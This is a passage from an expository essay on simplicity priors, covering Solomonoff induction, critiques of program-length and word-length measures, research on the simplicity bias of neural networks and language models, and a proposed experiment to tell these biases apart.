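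The third reply is that whoever chooses the machine can build in any hypothesis they like. The brain resembles Müller's odd machine: it can run an ordinary program after a short instruction, but an ordinary machine needs an enormous program to simulate the brain. If witches then count as simple, it is because someone chose a machine that already had the concept. The person who made the suggestion largely accepted this, and concluded that some further argument has to decide between a brain and a programming language. The objection applies to programming languages too, because nobody has proved that a textbook machine is as free of built-in hypotheses as it looks.

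### Neth's dilemma

These differences may still disappear in the long run. If two people use the Solomonoff prior on different machines, each prior gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. A standard theorem then implies that, with probability 1 according to either prior, their predictions converge as data accumulate.

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Its defenders usually answer that we can approximate it, for example by searching for short programs and stopping after a set time. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they can't combine this answer with the appeal to convergence, because the approximations people can use need not converge as the exact priors do. Sterkenburg also takes up this dilemma.

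The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The construction starts with any computable method of prediction and builds a sequence one digit at a time, each time choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method will never predict it better than a coin toss would.

Suppose that after seeing n digits, of which k are 1s, a method gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1. We can build a sequence it predicts badly by always writing the digit it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The method first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2, and so on. The result is 010101, the same alternating pattern as before. A method that includes the repeat rule learns this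 sequence almost immediately, and the two methods' predictions will differ forever.

Every computable method has a sequence like this, but different methods can have different ones. Two approximations of the Solomonoff prior may therefore never agree, however much data they share, and more data can even drive them further apart. We could prevent this by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But that would assume something about what the world is like, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

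A defender might say that they really hold the exact prior and use the approximation only to calculate it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior that it can't compute. The defender's reply is even less promising for language models, because a model's predictions are whatever its computations produce. If a model has a prior, that prior is computable, and nothing guarantees that more data would remove its peculiarities.

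### Every predictor favours something simple

Sterkenburg goes further and argues that the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior is nearly empty. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a time limit under which that predictor counts as an approximation. The machine only has to run the predictor first, and the time limit has to stop the machine before it runs anything else.

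Saying that a predictor prefers simple hypotheses also conveys almost nothing, because every set of probabilities has a matching measure of length in which more probable hypotheses are shorter. If a model gives the witch a probability of 1/8 and the repeat rule a probability of 1/64, the witch takes 3 bits and the repeat rule takes 6. The model follows Occam's razor perfectly by that measure, and a model with any other preferences would do the same by its own measure.

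A claim about simplicity bias is still meaningful if someone chooses the measure of simplicity without looking at the predictor's own probabilities, because the claim could then be false. Two examples are "the model prefers hypotheses with fewer English words" and "the model prefers hypotheses with shorter Python programs". Sterkenburg advises asking which bias a learning method has and for which kinds of data that bias is appropriate.

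### The case for human language

In *Algorithmic priors and human nature* (2026), the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that priors based on description length should use a language that suits human beings as communicators. The ideal language would have words for exactly the categories that exist in nature, but we don't know that language. Finding out which concepts fit nature is one of the main purposes of inquiry, so we can't be required to know them before we start. We still need some limit on the choice of language, because in a language where only fairies had short descriptions, we would begin almost certain that fairies were behind everything. Pruss proposes human language as the limit.

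He gives two reasons to think that this choice leads to truth. The first is that being human may require us to place some trust in human nature. The second is that this trust is justified if a good God who loves the truth created us. The first reason explains why we might have to rely on our language, but not why it would be reliable. The second will convince only people who already believe that such a God created us.

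The commenter who defended English under Yudkowsky's essay argued that a language reflects its speakers' experience, so its short descriptions carry useful information about their surroundings. In the commenter's view, Norse people would have coped quite badly with daily life if they had measured simplicity in Turing machine code instead of their own language. Even the idea that giant animals cause earthquakes was a reasonable guess, since animals caused many other things around them. On this view, Thor is a bad theory because he doesn't hold up when people investigate lightning, not because of Occam's razor.

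This defence works best for things people talk about and deal with every day. The LessWrong post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares a person's concepts to a programming language in which the most useful concepts have the shortest codes. A cook needs to tell a boning knife from a filleting knife, while most people can call both kitchen knives. The post adds that evolution has equipped us with many social concepts, which are probably very useful for dealing with people but unreliable for anything else. The concept of anger, for example, is a short code that helps us predict what a neighbour will do, but it is a poor way to predict lightning.

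Other languages have biases too. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, wrote that English favours "agenty mind-stuff" while Turing machines favour cellular automata and other systems that change in separate steps. Maxwell's equations describe smoothly varying fields, so a program for a Turing machine has to define some continuous mathematics before it can use them. This adds far less to the program's length than defining a mind would, but the addition is due to the machine and not to electricity.

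### When a theory needs new words

Scientific revolutions are the hardest test for both defences of human language. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished ordinary science, which works within an accepted set of concepts, from revolutionary science, which replaces them. Pruss grants that the existing scientific language is a sensible measure of simplicity during ordinary periods. But in a revolution, the new theory may be impossible to state in the old language, or may take so many words that it looks much less plausible than it is.

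Suppose a new theory needs 2,000 bits of definitions in the old language but encodes each observation in 5 fewer bits than the old theory does. After 400 observations, the savings equal the length of the definitions. In a language that already had the right words, the theory might need only 50 extra bits, and 10 observations would be enough. The old language delays the new theory but doesn't block it, as long as people can define the new words using old ones and the observations keep coming.

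People do seem to revise their languages in this way. The commenter who described the bias of English thought someone who started with that bias would eventually learn to build an interpreter for mathematics, as humanity has done. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* suggests that people change their mental language once they have met enough unusual cases to make the change worthwhile.

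But if the language changes, so does the ranking. "A virus caused the fever" is a short sentence today, but in 1800 it would have needed a long explanation of what we now mean by a virus. It became short because evidence convinced people that viruses exist. English summarizes what its speakers have learned, which makes it useful but also means it can't be a neutral starting point. Someone who uses today's English to set a prior and then counts the old experiments as evidence is counting them twice, the same mistake as with the ten coin tosses.

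This weakens Pruss's proposal as an account of where inquiry should begin. It does less to weaken the commenter's more modest claim that English contains useful information. But a language can't contain information about something its speakers haven't yet encountered, so it helps least with theories that need new concepts.

### What a gap between words and programs can mean

If no language is privileged, verbal length and program length are two different measures, and neither is the true one. Each depends on a choice of language, such as present-day English for counting words or a particular machine for counting bits. A disagreement between the measures is most informative when it is much larger than the translation constant between reasonable choices of machine. Thor and Maxwell's equations probably meet this condition in any ordinary programming language, since simulating a mind takes much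 more code than an interpreter does. A difference of 20 bits between the programs for two rules is too small to meet it.

We can then test which measure predicts better by turning each into a prior, using both to predict the same new observations, and adding up −log₂ of the probability that each gave to what happened. The measure with the lower total predicted better in that domain. Sentence length in English might well do better at explaining why a neighbour slammed the door and much worse at explaining lightning. To rely on this test, we still have to assume that the measure that has predicted well so far will continue to, and grue shows that past data can't guarantee that.

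A language model that gives Thor a higher prior than Maxwell's equations is therefore wrong if that preference makes it worse at predicting lightning, not merely because Thor needs a longer program.

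## Where could a language model's simplicity bias come from?

A language model could come to favour simple hypotheses in two ways. Its network may produce simple behaviour more readily than complex behaviour, whatever data it is trained on. Or the model may learn from human text what people find easy to say. A bias from the network could resemble a preference for short programs, while a bias from the text would more probably favour hypotheses that take few words to state.

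### Random weights and simple functions

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them gradually until the outputs match the training examples. A large network could match the same examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give wrong answers on new cases. Trained networks usually do well on new cases anyway, so something must steer training towards the good solutions.

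Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the cause in untrained networks. Their main example was a small network that took in seven bits and answered with one. Seven bits have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 answers describes everything the network does, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each string appeared. Some appeared again and again, though there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all strings had been equally likely. The researchers estimated that the probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude.

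To test whether the common strings were simple, they used a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. In 010101..., the first piece is 0, the second is 1, and the third runs to the end because everything after the first two digits repeats what came before. The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over forward and backward readings, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. That logarithm is 7 for these strings.

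| What the network does | Its 128 answers | Pieces | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0000... | special case | 7 |
| Copies the last input bit | 0101... | 3 | 21 |
| Copies the first input bit | 64 zeros, then 64 ones | 3 | 21 |
| Follows no pattern | irregular | roughly 20 or more | roughly 140 or more |

Every function that appeared often had low complexity. The same was true when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how often changing one input bit changes its output.

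A counting argument explains part of the bias. Suppose random weights produce a certain function with probability 1/8. At most eight functions can be that probable, so we can identify this one by describing the network and then giving the function's place in a ranking by probability, which takes 3 bits. In general, a function with probability p needs only about −log₂ p bits beyond the description of the network, which is short because it only has to list the layers and how they connect. A very probable function therefore can't be very complex. The argument behind the Solomonoff prior is similar, but uses coin tosses instead of random weights. The counting argument doesn't show that every simple function is probable, or that a network must favour any function at all, so the experiments had to establish the bias.

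### How strong the bias has to be

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a mild preference for simplicity would still leave most of the probability on complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary random network computes any given function of complexity K with a probability that falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth. There are about 2^80 times as many functions with complexity 100 as with complexity 20, but each is about 2^80 times less probable, so the two groups have similar total probabilities. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), the more complex group would be about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) times as probable in total.

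To test whether this matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues compared ordinary networks with ones that had a weaker bias. They weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common in the type of network they used. They trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. The ordinary networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

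Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions were so numerous that this bias was too weak to offset them, and the trained networks typically learned functions more complex than the correct one.

Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, although they had to use a cruder measure of complexity. They also found that, among the functions that fit the examples, training mostly produces each one in proportion to how often random weights produce it. The random starting point therefore acts much like a prior. However, they expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training adds.

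### Simple by which measure?

Lempel-Ziv complexity differs from program length because it detects repetition but misses patterns that take calculation to find. For example, it assigns high complexity to the digits of π, although a short program can print them. The networks in these experiments were also small enough that several measures of complexity were correlated. The results therefore show a bias towards simplicity without establishing that the networks favour short programs in particular.

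A mathematical proof in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) shows how different the measures can be. The paper analyses a machine with layers of k nodes and a single node on top that gives the answer. Each node applies a randomly chosen logical rule, such as "a and b", to all the outputs of the layer below. The machine's truth table lists its answer to each of the 2^k possible inputs. Adding a layer at the bottom sends each input to a randomly chosen row of the old table, so the share of 1s in the table drifts randomly with each added layer.

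After enough layers, most possible numbers of 1s become about equally likely. But few tables have very few 1s or very many. With three inputs, 8 tables have a single 1, while 70 have four 1s and four 0s. Each of the 8 therefore gets a larger share of the probability. In Fink (2026), in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, the formulas matched computer experiments, and for three inputs and three layers they give these probabilities:

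| Function of a, b and c | Number of 1s in its table | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always false | 0 | 0.0755 |
| "a and b and c" | 1 | 0.0112 |
| "a" (copy one input) | 4 | 0.0021 |
| Any function, if all 256 were equally likely | – | 0.0039 |

The bias is strongest at a depth of around 2^k layers. Much deeper machines almost always produce "always true" or "always false". The bias depends only on the number of 1s in a function's truth table, although Fink describes it as a movement towards algorithmic probability, the kind the Solomonoff prior assigns. Copying one input is among the shortest programs, yet the machine produces it less often than it would if all functions were equally likely, and less than a fifth as often as "a and b and c".

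The simplicity bias of trained networks includes some sensitivity to pattern, which Fink's proof doesn't explain. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used only target functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, their networks still made more errors on those with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. Fink conjectures that any repeated use of local rules that lose information produces a bias towards simplicity, but the conjecture doesn't specify which kind of simplicity.

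### Short and simple can come apart

All these experiments estimate what fraction of the possible weight settings produces a given function. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) turns this fraction into a two-part code. If a sender and a receiver both know the network's design, and one in a thousand weight settings gives predictions close enough to the intended ones, the sender needs about 10 bits to identify the function. Functions produced by a larger fraction of the settings need shorter messages.

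With more data, the predictions have to be closer, so the message becomes longer. After n observations, its length is roughly λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the acceptable region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In a simple statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, it also depends on how much a small error in each weight worsens the predictions.

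Bayesian learning can favour one of two equally short programs. Suppose both programs depend on one stored bit, which a machine misreads with a small probability e. One program reads the bit once. The other reads it three times and takes the majority, so it fails only if at least two readings are wrong, with probability about 3e². If one failure in a thousand is acceptable, e can be at most 1 in 1,000 for the first program but about 1 in 55 for the second. Specifying e precisely enough therefore takes about 10 bits for the first program and 6 for the second. The second program gets more weight because it is more robust to misreadings.

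Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated learning coefficient generally tolerated less compression before their predictions got worse. When the compression method stored each weight with fewer bits, this relationship was nearly linear over much of training. The results support using the learning coefficient to measure the complexity of a whole model, but they don't show how complex the model judges a particular hypothesis in a prompt to be. Researchers also don't yet understand well how ordinary training relates to the Bayesian learning that the theory describes.

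The argument could also be circular. Sterkenburg pointed out that any set of probabilities defines a matching measure of length, in which more probable functions count as shorter. By that measure, random weights favour short functions by definition. The Oxford result is informative because it uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is defined independently of the network.

### Do these results carry over to language models?

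Even an untrained transformer, the type of network most language models use, strongly favours some tokens over others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. One model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10 percent of the sequences, and the favoured token changed with the random starting weights. The effect was much weaker in another design. Traces of these biases lasted through training, and the researchers could use them to tell models apart. Nothing about the favoured tokens makes them simple, so a network can start out with biases that simplicity doesn't explain, whether it is judged by words or by programs.

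Transformers also seem to be biased towards local patterns, even when a program describing a distant pattern would be just as short. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, rearranged English text in reversible ways, for example by moving all the even-numbered symbols of a sentence in front of the odd-numbered ones. A very short program can undo this, so rearranging the text hardly changes its program length. Yet a text was harder for transformers to learn when the preceding few symbols were less useful for predicting the next one.

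Training can change these starting biases a great deal. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that a network trained on huge amounts of text can have entirely different inductive biases from one that learns a task from scratch. A finished language model's weights are far from random, and they don't change when it compares hypotheses in a prompt, which it does through in-context learning.

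### Choosing the simplest sufficient hypothesis

For *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data to study in-context learning. In one experiment, the data were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols just before it. In an order-1 chain it depends only on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain on the last three. An order-3 table of probabilities can describe any order-1 chain perfectly by ignoring the two extra symbols, so fit alone never favours order 1.

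Half the training sequences came from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains, with new random probabilities each time. The researchers showed the model new sequences of 300 symbols and compared its predictions with the symbol frequencies in each sequence. For order-1 sequences, its predictions matched how often each symbol followed the preceding symbol. For order-3 sequences, they matched how often each symbol followed the preceding group of three.

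In a second experiment, the model had to predict a number from 10 or 20 input numbers, each multiplied by a hidden weight. In the simple version, half the hidden weights were zero. With 20 inputs and 15 examples, for instance, many sets of weights fit every example exactly, including some that use all the inputs. The model's predictions were closest to those of the solution that used only the first half of the inputs.

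Deora and colleagues explain both results with Bayes' rule. For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V symbols, the probability of the data under order s is approximately

log P(data | s) ≈ log-probability under the best-fitting table − [V^s (V − 1) / 2] × log T

The subtracted term is a penalty for the number of probabilities in the table. With three symbols, an order-1 table has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 table has 54. At 300 symbols, the penalties are about 25 and 222 bits, so order 3 has to fit the data almost 200 bits better to be the more probable hypothesis. If the sequence is order 3 and the larger table fits it better by one bit per symbol, the gain is 300 bits and order 3 is more probable. After only 100 symbols, the gain would be 100 bits and the difference in penalties about 159, so order 1 would still be more probable.

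Both orders have the same prior, so the preference for the simpler one comes from the likelihood, as it did with the number hidden between 1 and 10 or between 1 and 100. The simpler order is the one with fewer free quantities, and the experiment used no words that could have favoured either order.

The preference also depended on the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-2 or order-3 chains, the models no longer used order-1 frequencies for order-1 sequences, but a mixture with only 10 percent order-1 chains was enough for a model to learn them. The transformer's design therefore makes the preference possible, but a model develops it only if its training data includes simple cases.

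They also tried OpenAI's GPT-4, an older model trained mostly on human text. The prompts showed strings of five to seven bits, with labels that matched both of two rules. One rule was to copy the first bit, and the other was to take the majority of three particular bits. On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. It could follow the majority rule when only that rule matched the examples. But copying the first bit is simpler in words, as a program and as a logical formula, so a bias toward any of these kinds of simplicity could explain the choice.

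### From common sentences to easy hypotheses

Training on human text could produce a preference for easily worded hypotheses even in a network with no simplicity bias of its own. Training reduces the loss, which is the surprisal of the actual next token. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the text.

Suppose the words "The ship sank because of a" occur 100 times in a text, followed 60 times by "storm", 39 times by "leak" and once by "witch". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 1.58 bits. A model that gives them 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.04 bits, the lowest possible. For the second model, "storm" has a surprisal of 0.7 bits and "witch" 6.6 bits. These probabilities match how often each word appears in the text, but storms may have sunk more or fewer than 60 percent of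 the ships.

How easily a hypothesis can be worded matters more when a model writes out possible explanations before it answers. A hypothesis whose wording takes 5 bits has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing each time the model suggests one. At 15 bits, the chance is 1 in 32,768. Over ten independent suggestions, the model has about a 27 percent chance of producing the first wording at least once, and about a 0.03 percent chance of producing the second. If it stops at the first explanation that fits, it will usually settle on one that is easy to word, even if it would have judged a hypothesis that is harder to word more probable had it thought of it.

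Several things can weaken this effect. A hypothesis usually has many wordings, and their probabilities add up. A model can also build a complicated hypothesis in small steps, each with low surprisal, or write a program instead of a sentence. The prompt also changes the probabilities. In a physics problem, "electric charge" may be a more likely continuation than "an angry god".

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning* gives this idea a formula. To model how people learn concepts from a few examples, *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) gives each program a prior that comes from sentences:

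P(program) = Σ P(sentence) × P(program | sentence)

The sum includes every sentence that might express the program. The Python rules `x%2==1` and `x%7==3` both have six characters, so a prior based on program length treats them equally. In English, they are "odd numbers" and "numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7". If these phrases had surprisals of 12 and 35 bits, and neither rule had any other wording, a prior based on English would give the rule for odd numbers about eight million times the weight. That prior may describe human learners well, since they talk about odd numbers much more often. Whether a language model has the same prior is an empirical question.

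### Shorter text, commoner words and writers' beliefs

At least three things can make the wording of a hypothesis more probable, and they have different consequences.

| Effect | Example | What stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | "It rained" or "Water fell from the clouds as rain" | the meaning |
| Commoner words | "A storm sank it" or "A squall sank it" | the number of words |
| Writers' beliefs | "The Moon orbits the Earth" or "The Earth orbits the Moon" | the words themselves |

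Length affects a hypothesis's probability because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number no greater than 1. At an average of 3 bits per token, a 5-token hypothesis has a surprisal of 15 bits and a 15-token hypothesis has 45. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this difference, so an experiment's results can depend on whether the researcher uses total or average surprisal.

Using more common words lowers a sentence's surprisal without making it shorter. "Squall" is rarer than "storm", but swapping them hardly changes what a program would have to simulate. If a model rated the storm as more plausible only because the word is more common, its rating would be based on word frequency rather than on how likely the event is, although storms may also be more common than squalls.

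The two sentences about the Moon contain the same words, so neither length nor word frequency can explain why one is more probable. People wrote the true one more often because they believed it. This kind of preference can be useful, because the writers' beliefs rest on evidence the model never saw. But Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world also interferes when people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

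People also mention ideas they don't believe. They write about Thor far more often than they attribute lightning to him, and a model could learn both facts, since text about Norse myths differs from text about the weather.

### An early experiment with words and programs

Before the current generation of language models, Kumar, Correa and colleagues tested whether human descriptions can pass on human biases (*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, 2022). They repeatedly asked people to guess the colour of a hidden tile in a 4 × 4 grid of red and white tiles so that the grid would follow "a very simple rule". They passed each result to the next person, which produced grids that people find natural. They then used a small network to generate control grids with similar statistics but without the human choices.

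The researchers trained an artificial agent to uncover all the red tiles on a grid while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the control grids, but the agent did better on the control grids, even though it had trained only on human ones. It had evidently learned something other than the human idea of a simple rule.

They then trained new agents to also predict a numerical summary of a description of the grid. The descriptions came in four kinds.

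| What the agent learned to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| People's descriptions, such as a "U shape" | better on human grids, as people were |
| Automatic lists of every red tile's position | better on control grids |
| Programs that could reuse ready-made parts | better on human grids |
| Programs built only from basic moves | no significant difference |

Both people's descriptions and programs with a library of reusable parts made the agent more human-like. Grids with shorter descriptions also had shorter programs when the programming language had such a library, but Kumar and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two lengths when it didn't. They conclude that abstraction is what matters, whether it comes in words or in code. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' work on drawings and block towers.

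The agents acquired a human bias from human text, which supports the idea that such text carries human biases. But the agents were small networks that never read ordinary text, and the grids involved no gods, witches or other minds. The grids that were simple to describe in words were also simple to describe as programs, so the experiment couldn't show which kind of simplicity an agent would follow if the two differed.

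### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers have fine-tuned models on ambiguous examples, but no known study varies a rule's verbal length and program length independently. A test could use pairs of rules that label numbers "yes" or "no". The experimenter would show the model labelled numbers that fit both rules equally well, then ask it to label a number on which the rules disagree. Its answer would show which rule it favoured before seeing the examples. Three kinds of pair would separate the effects of verbal length and program length.

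Two rules can be equally long in English but have programs of different lengths. "The number is odd" and "The number is prime" have four words each. In Python, the first is `x%2==1`, at 48 bits, and the second can be `x>1 and all(x%i for i in range(2,x))`, at 288 bits. The examples could be 3, 7 and 13 for "yes" and 4, 8 and 12 for "no", which fit both rules. The rules give different answers for 9, because it is odd but not prime.

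"The number is a multiple of 5" and "The number is a multiple of 7" have the same number of words and equally long programs, but they probably have different surprisals because people probably mention multiples of 5 more often. The numbers 35, 70 and 140 fit both rules, while 10 fits only the first and 14 fits only the second.

This experiment, a version of Yudkowsky's "Fnord!", gives two rules different verbal lengths. One rule accepts numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7, and the other accepts numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5. Both accept 17, 52 and 87, but only the first accepts 10 and only the second accepts 12. The experimenter teaches the model a one-word name for one rule, such as "dax", and repeats the full wording of the other until the name and the wording have the same surprisal. In half the trials, the experimenter swaps which rule gets the name.

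If the experimenter has matched the other measures in each pair, the explanations make different predictions:

| If the model favours | Odd or prime | Multiples of 5 or 7 | Named or spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter programs | odd | no preference | no preference |
| Lower surprisal | no preference | multiples of 5 | no preference |
| Fewer words | no preference | no preference | the named rule |
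| Fewer 1s in the truth table, as in Fink's machine | prime | multiples of 7 | no preference |

The last row follows because only 31 of the numbers from 0 to 127 are prime, while 64 are odd. A bias inherited from the network could therefore rank the two rules in the opposite order from program length.

The numbers shown to the model can also favour one rule. If someone drew three odd numbers below 20 at random, all three would be prime about a third of the time, so seeing only primes favours the prime rule by about 1.5 bits if the model assumes that the numbers came from the rule. The experimenter can subtract this or tell the model how the numbers were chosen. The gap in program length also depends on the programming language. Mathematica has built-in commands for both properties, `OddQ[x]` and `PrimeQ[x]`, which reduce the gap from 240 bits to 16. The experimenter should fix the language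 in advance and include pairs of rules whose order by program length stays the same in several languages.

Two additions would help locate the cause. The experimenter could let the model think of the rules itself in some trials and give it both rules in others, to find out whether wording affects the search for hypotheses or the judgement between them. If the model preferred easy wordings only when it had to think of the rules, the preference would come from the search. The experimenter could also use pairs like the two sentences about the Moon, once about our world and once about an invented one with unfamiliar names, to measure the effect of writers' beliefs. A preference based on beliefs about the real Moon should disappear in the invented world.

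The size of a model's preference is informative, as well as its direction. Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra 8-bit character of Python would make a rule 256 times less probable. The experimenter could hold wording constant and plot the base-2 logarithm of the model's odds in favor of the rule with the shorter program against the difference in program length in bits. A slope of 1 would match the prior, and a slope of 0 would mean program length made no difference.

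## Do language models learn and state the logically simplest rule?

A logical formula falls between a sentence and a program. It is exact, like a program, but it uses only a few operators, such as "and", "or" and "not", so researchers can look for a rule's shortest formula and count its parts. Psychologists have used this count to predict which rules people find easy to learn, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. Some tests measure which rules a model can learn from examples. Others have the model state its rule in words, which sometimes gives quite different results.

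### Why some rules are easier for people

The psychologist Jacob Feldman found in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that people learn a rule more easily when it has a short logical formula. His measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of times the shortest formula mentions a feature. Suppose a species of amoeba has a nucleus that is "large and dark, or large and light". This description mentions features four times, but the shading makes no difference, so the formula shortens to "large" and has a complexity of 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

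Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. People briefly studied all the possible amoebas, sorted into members and non-members of a species, and then classified them one by one. Across 41 types of rule, they made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the rule was longer, and fewer when the members were the smaller group. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in people's scores.

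The measure also accounts for an older result. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared how hard people found six types of rule about three features. The shortest formulas for these rules have complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. Difficulty rose in the same order, and the three rules of complexity 6 were about equally hard.

In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's finding important within a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of learning. Feldman's complexity measure also depends on the choice of operators, just as program length depends on the choice of machine. "Large and dark, or small and light" has a complexity of 4 in Feldman's language. Adding an "if and only if" operator shortens it to "large if and only if dark", which has a complexity of 2, and that difference matters on a scale that runs from 1 to about 10.

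### Learning the meaning of "bnik"

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024), an early test of language models, had models work out the meaning of an invented word, "bnik", from examples. A model might read that Alice has 3 of 10 apples and does not have bnik of them, and then that she has 10 of 15 apples and does have bnik of them. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" for a new case. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50 percent.

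The researchers measured each meaning's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula, counting comparisons, multiplications, "and" and "or". "Less than 5" has one operator, while "between 5 and 10" has three because it joins two comparisons with "and". They tested 18 meanings at each of five levels of complexity, with 1,000 prompts per meaning.

Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer. Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four models, averaged 90 percent on meanings with one operator and 74 percent on those with five. Gemma 2-9B fell from 83 to 66 percent. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was statistically significant for three of the models but not quite for Qwen2-72B (p = 0.065), though each correlation was based on only five averages.

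The result is equally consistent with a preference for short formulas, short sentences or short programs. The table gives one meaning from each level, where x is the number of things Alice has and n is the total.

| Meaning of "bnik" | Operators | Verbal length | Python | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more than 5" | 1 | 3 words | `x>5` | 24 bits |
| "more than half" | 2 | 3 words | `x>n/2` | 40 bits |
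| "between 5 and 10" | 3 | 4 words | `5<x<10` | 48 bits |
| "between 5 and half" | 4 | 4 words | `5<x<n/2` | 56 bits |
| "between a fifth and half" | 5 | 5 words | `n/5<x<n/2` | 72 bits |

All three measures put these meanings in the same order, apart from ties in the word count.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of preference. A model that has correctly worked out "more than two-fifths" still has to calculate two-fifths of 83, so some of its mistakes may be in the arithmetic. A meaning with two cut-off points also has two regions where the examples leave the answer uncertain, so even a learner with no preference for simplicity would probably make more mistakes on it than on a meaning with one.

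### When equally long rules are not equally easy

Later experiments compared "more than" with "less than", which are much closer in length. "More than half" and "less than half" have three words each, the same number of operators, and equally long programs (`x>n/2` and `x<n/2`).

*Uncovering Implicit Bias in Large Language Models with Concept Learning Dataset* (2025) found that OLMo-2 and K2, two families of open models, learned "more than" meanings from examples more accurately than "less than" meanings. The gap was much smaller when the researchers stated the meaning outright, so most of it seems to arise when the models infer the meaning rather than when they apply it.

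Wang (2025), in *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, found the same advantage for "more than" in five versions of K2-65B saved at different points in its training. The advantage tended to be larger in the earlier versions. Research on people suggests a possible explanation. People are slower and less accurate with "less than", and they may understand "less than half" as "not more than half", which adds a hidden operator.

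Wang points out that one could change the logical language so that "less than" always takes an extra operator. Formula length would then predict the models' accuracy again. But choosing the language to fit the results would bring back the circularity that Sterkenburg pointed out. Word frequency is another possible explanation, since people probably write "more than half" more often than "less than half". The result would then be a case of lower surprisal at equal length, like the multiples of 5 and 7.

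Another possibility is that learners find some shapes of meaning easier regardless of length. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks on "at least 4", "at most 3" and "at least 6 or at most 2". The first two are monotone, meaning that adding objects can change the answer only once. The third switches from "yes" to "no" and back. But it is also the longest of the three, both in words and as a logical formula, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of shape and length.

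### Suspicious coincidences

In the experiments with "bnik", the examples came from one correct rule and the researchers scored the model against it. The proposed test with odd and prime numbers would instead use examples that fit several rules, and so does the number game. In that game, a computer program has printed 2, 16 and 4, and the player guesses whether it would also print 12. It would if the program prints even numbers, but not if it prints powers of 2. People tend to favour powers of 2, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if a program that could print any even number had printed only powers of 2.

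If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers that fit its rule, an example that fits two rules is more likely under the rule that fits fewer numbers, as with the number hidden between 1 and 10 or between 1 and 100. Each further example multiplies the advantage. From 1 to 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of 2, so three examples that fit both rules are (50/7)³, or about 364, times as likely under the powers-of-2 rule, an advantage of 8.5 bits.

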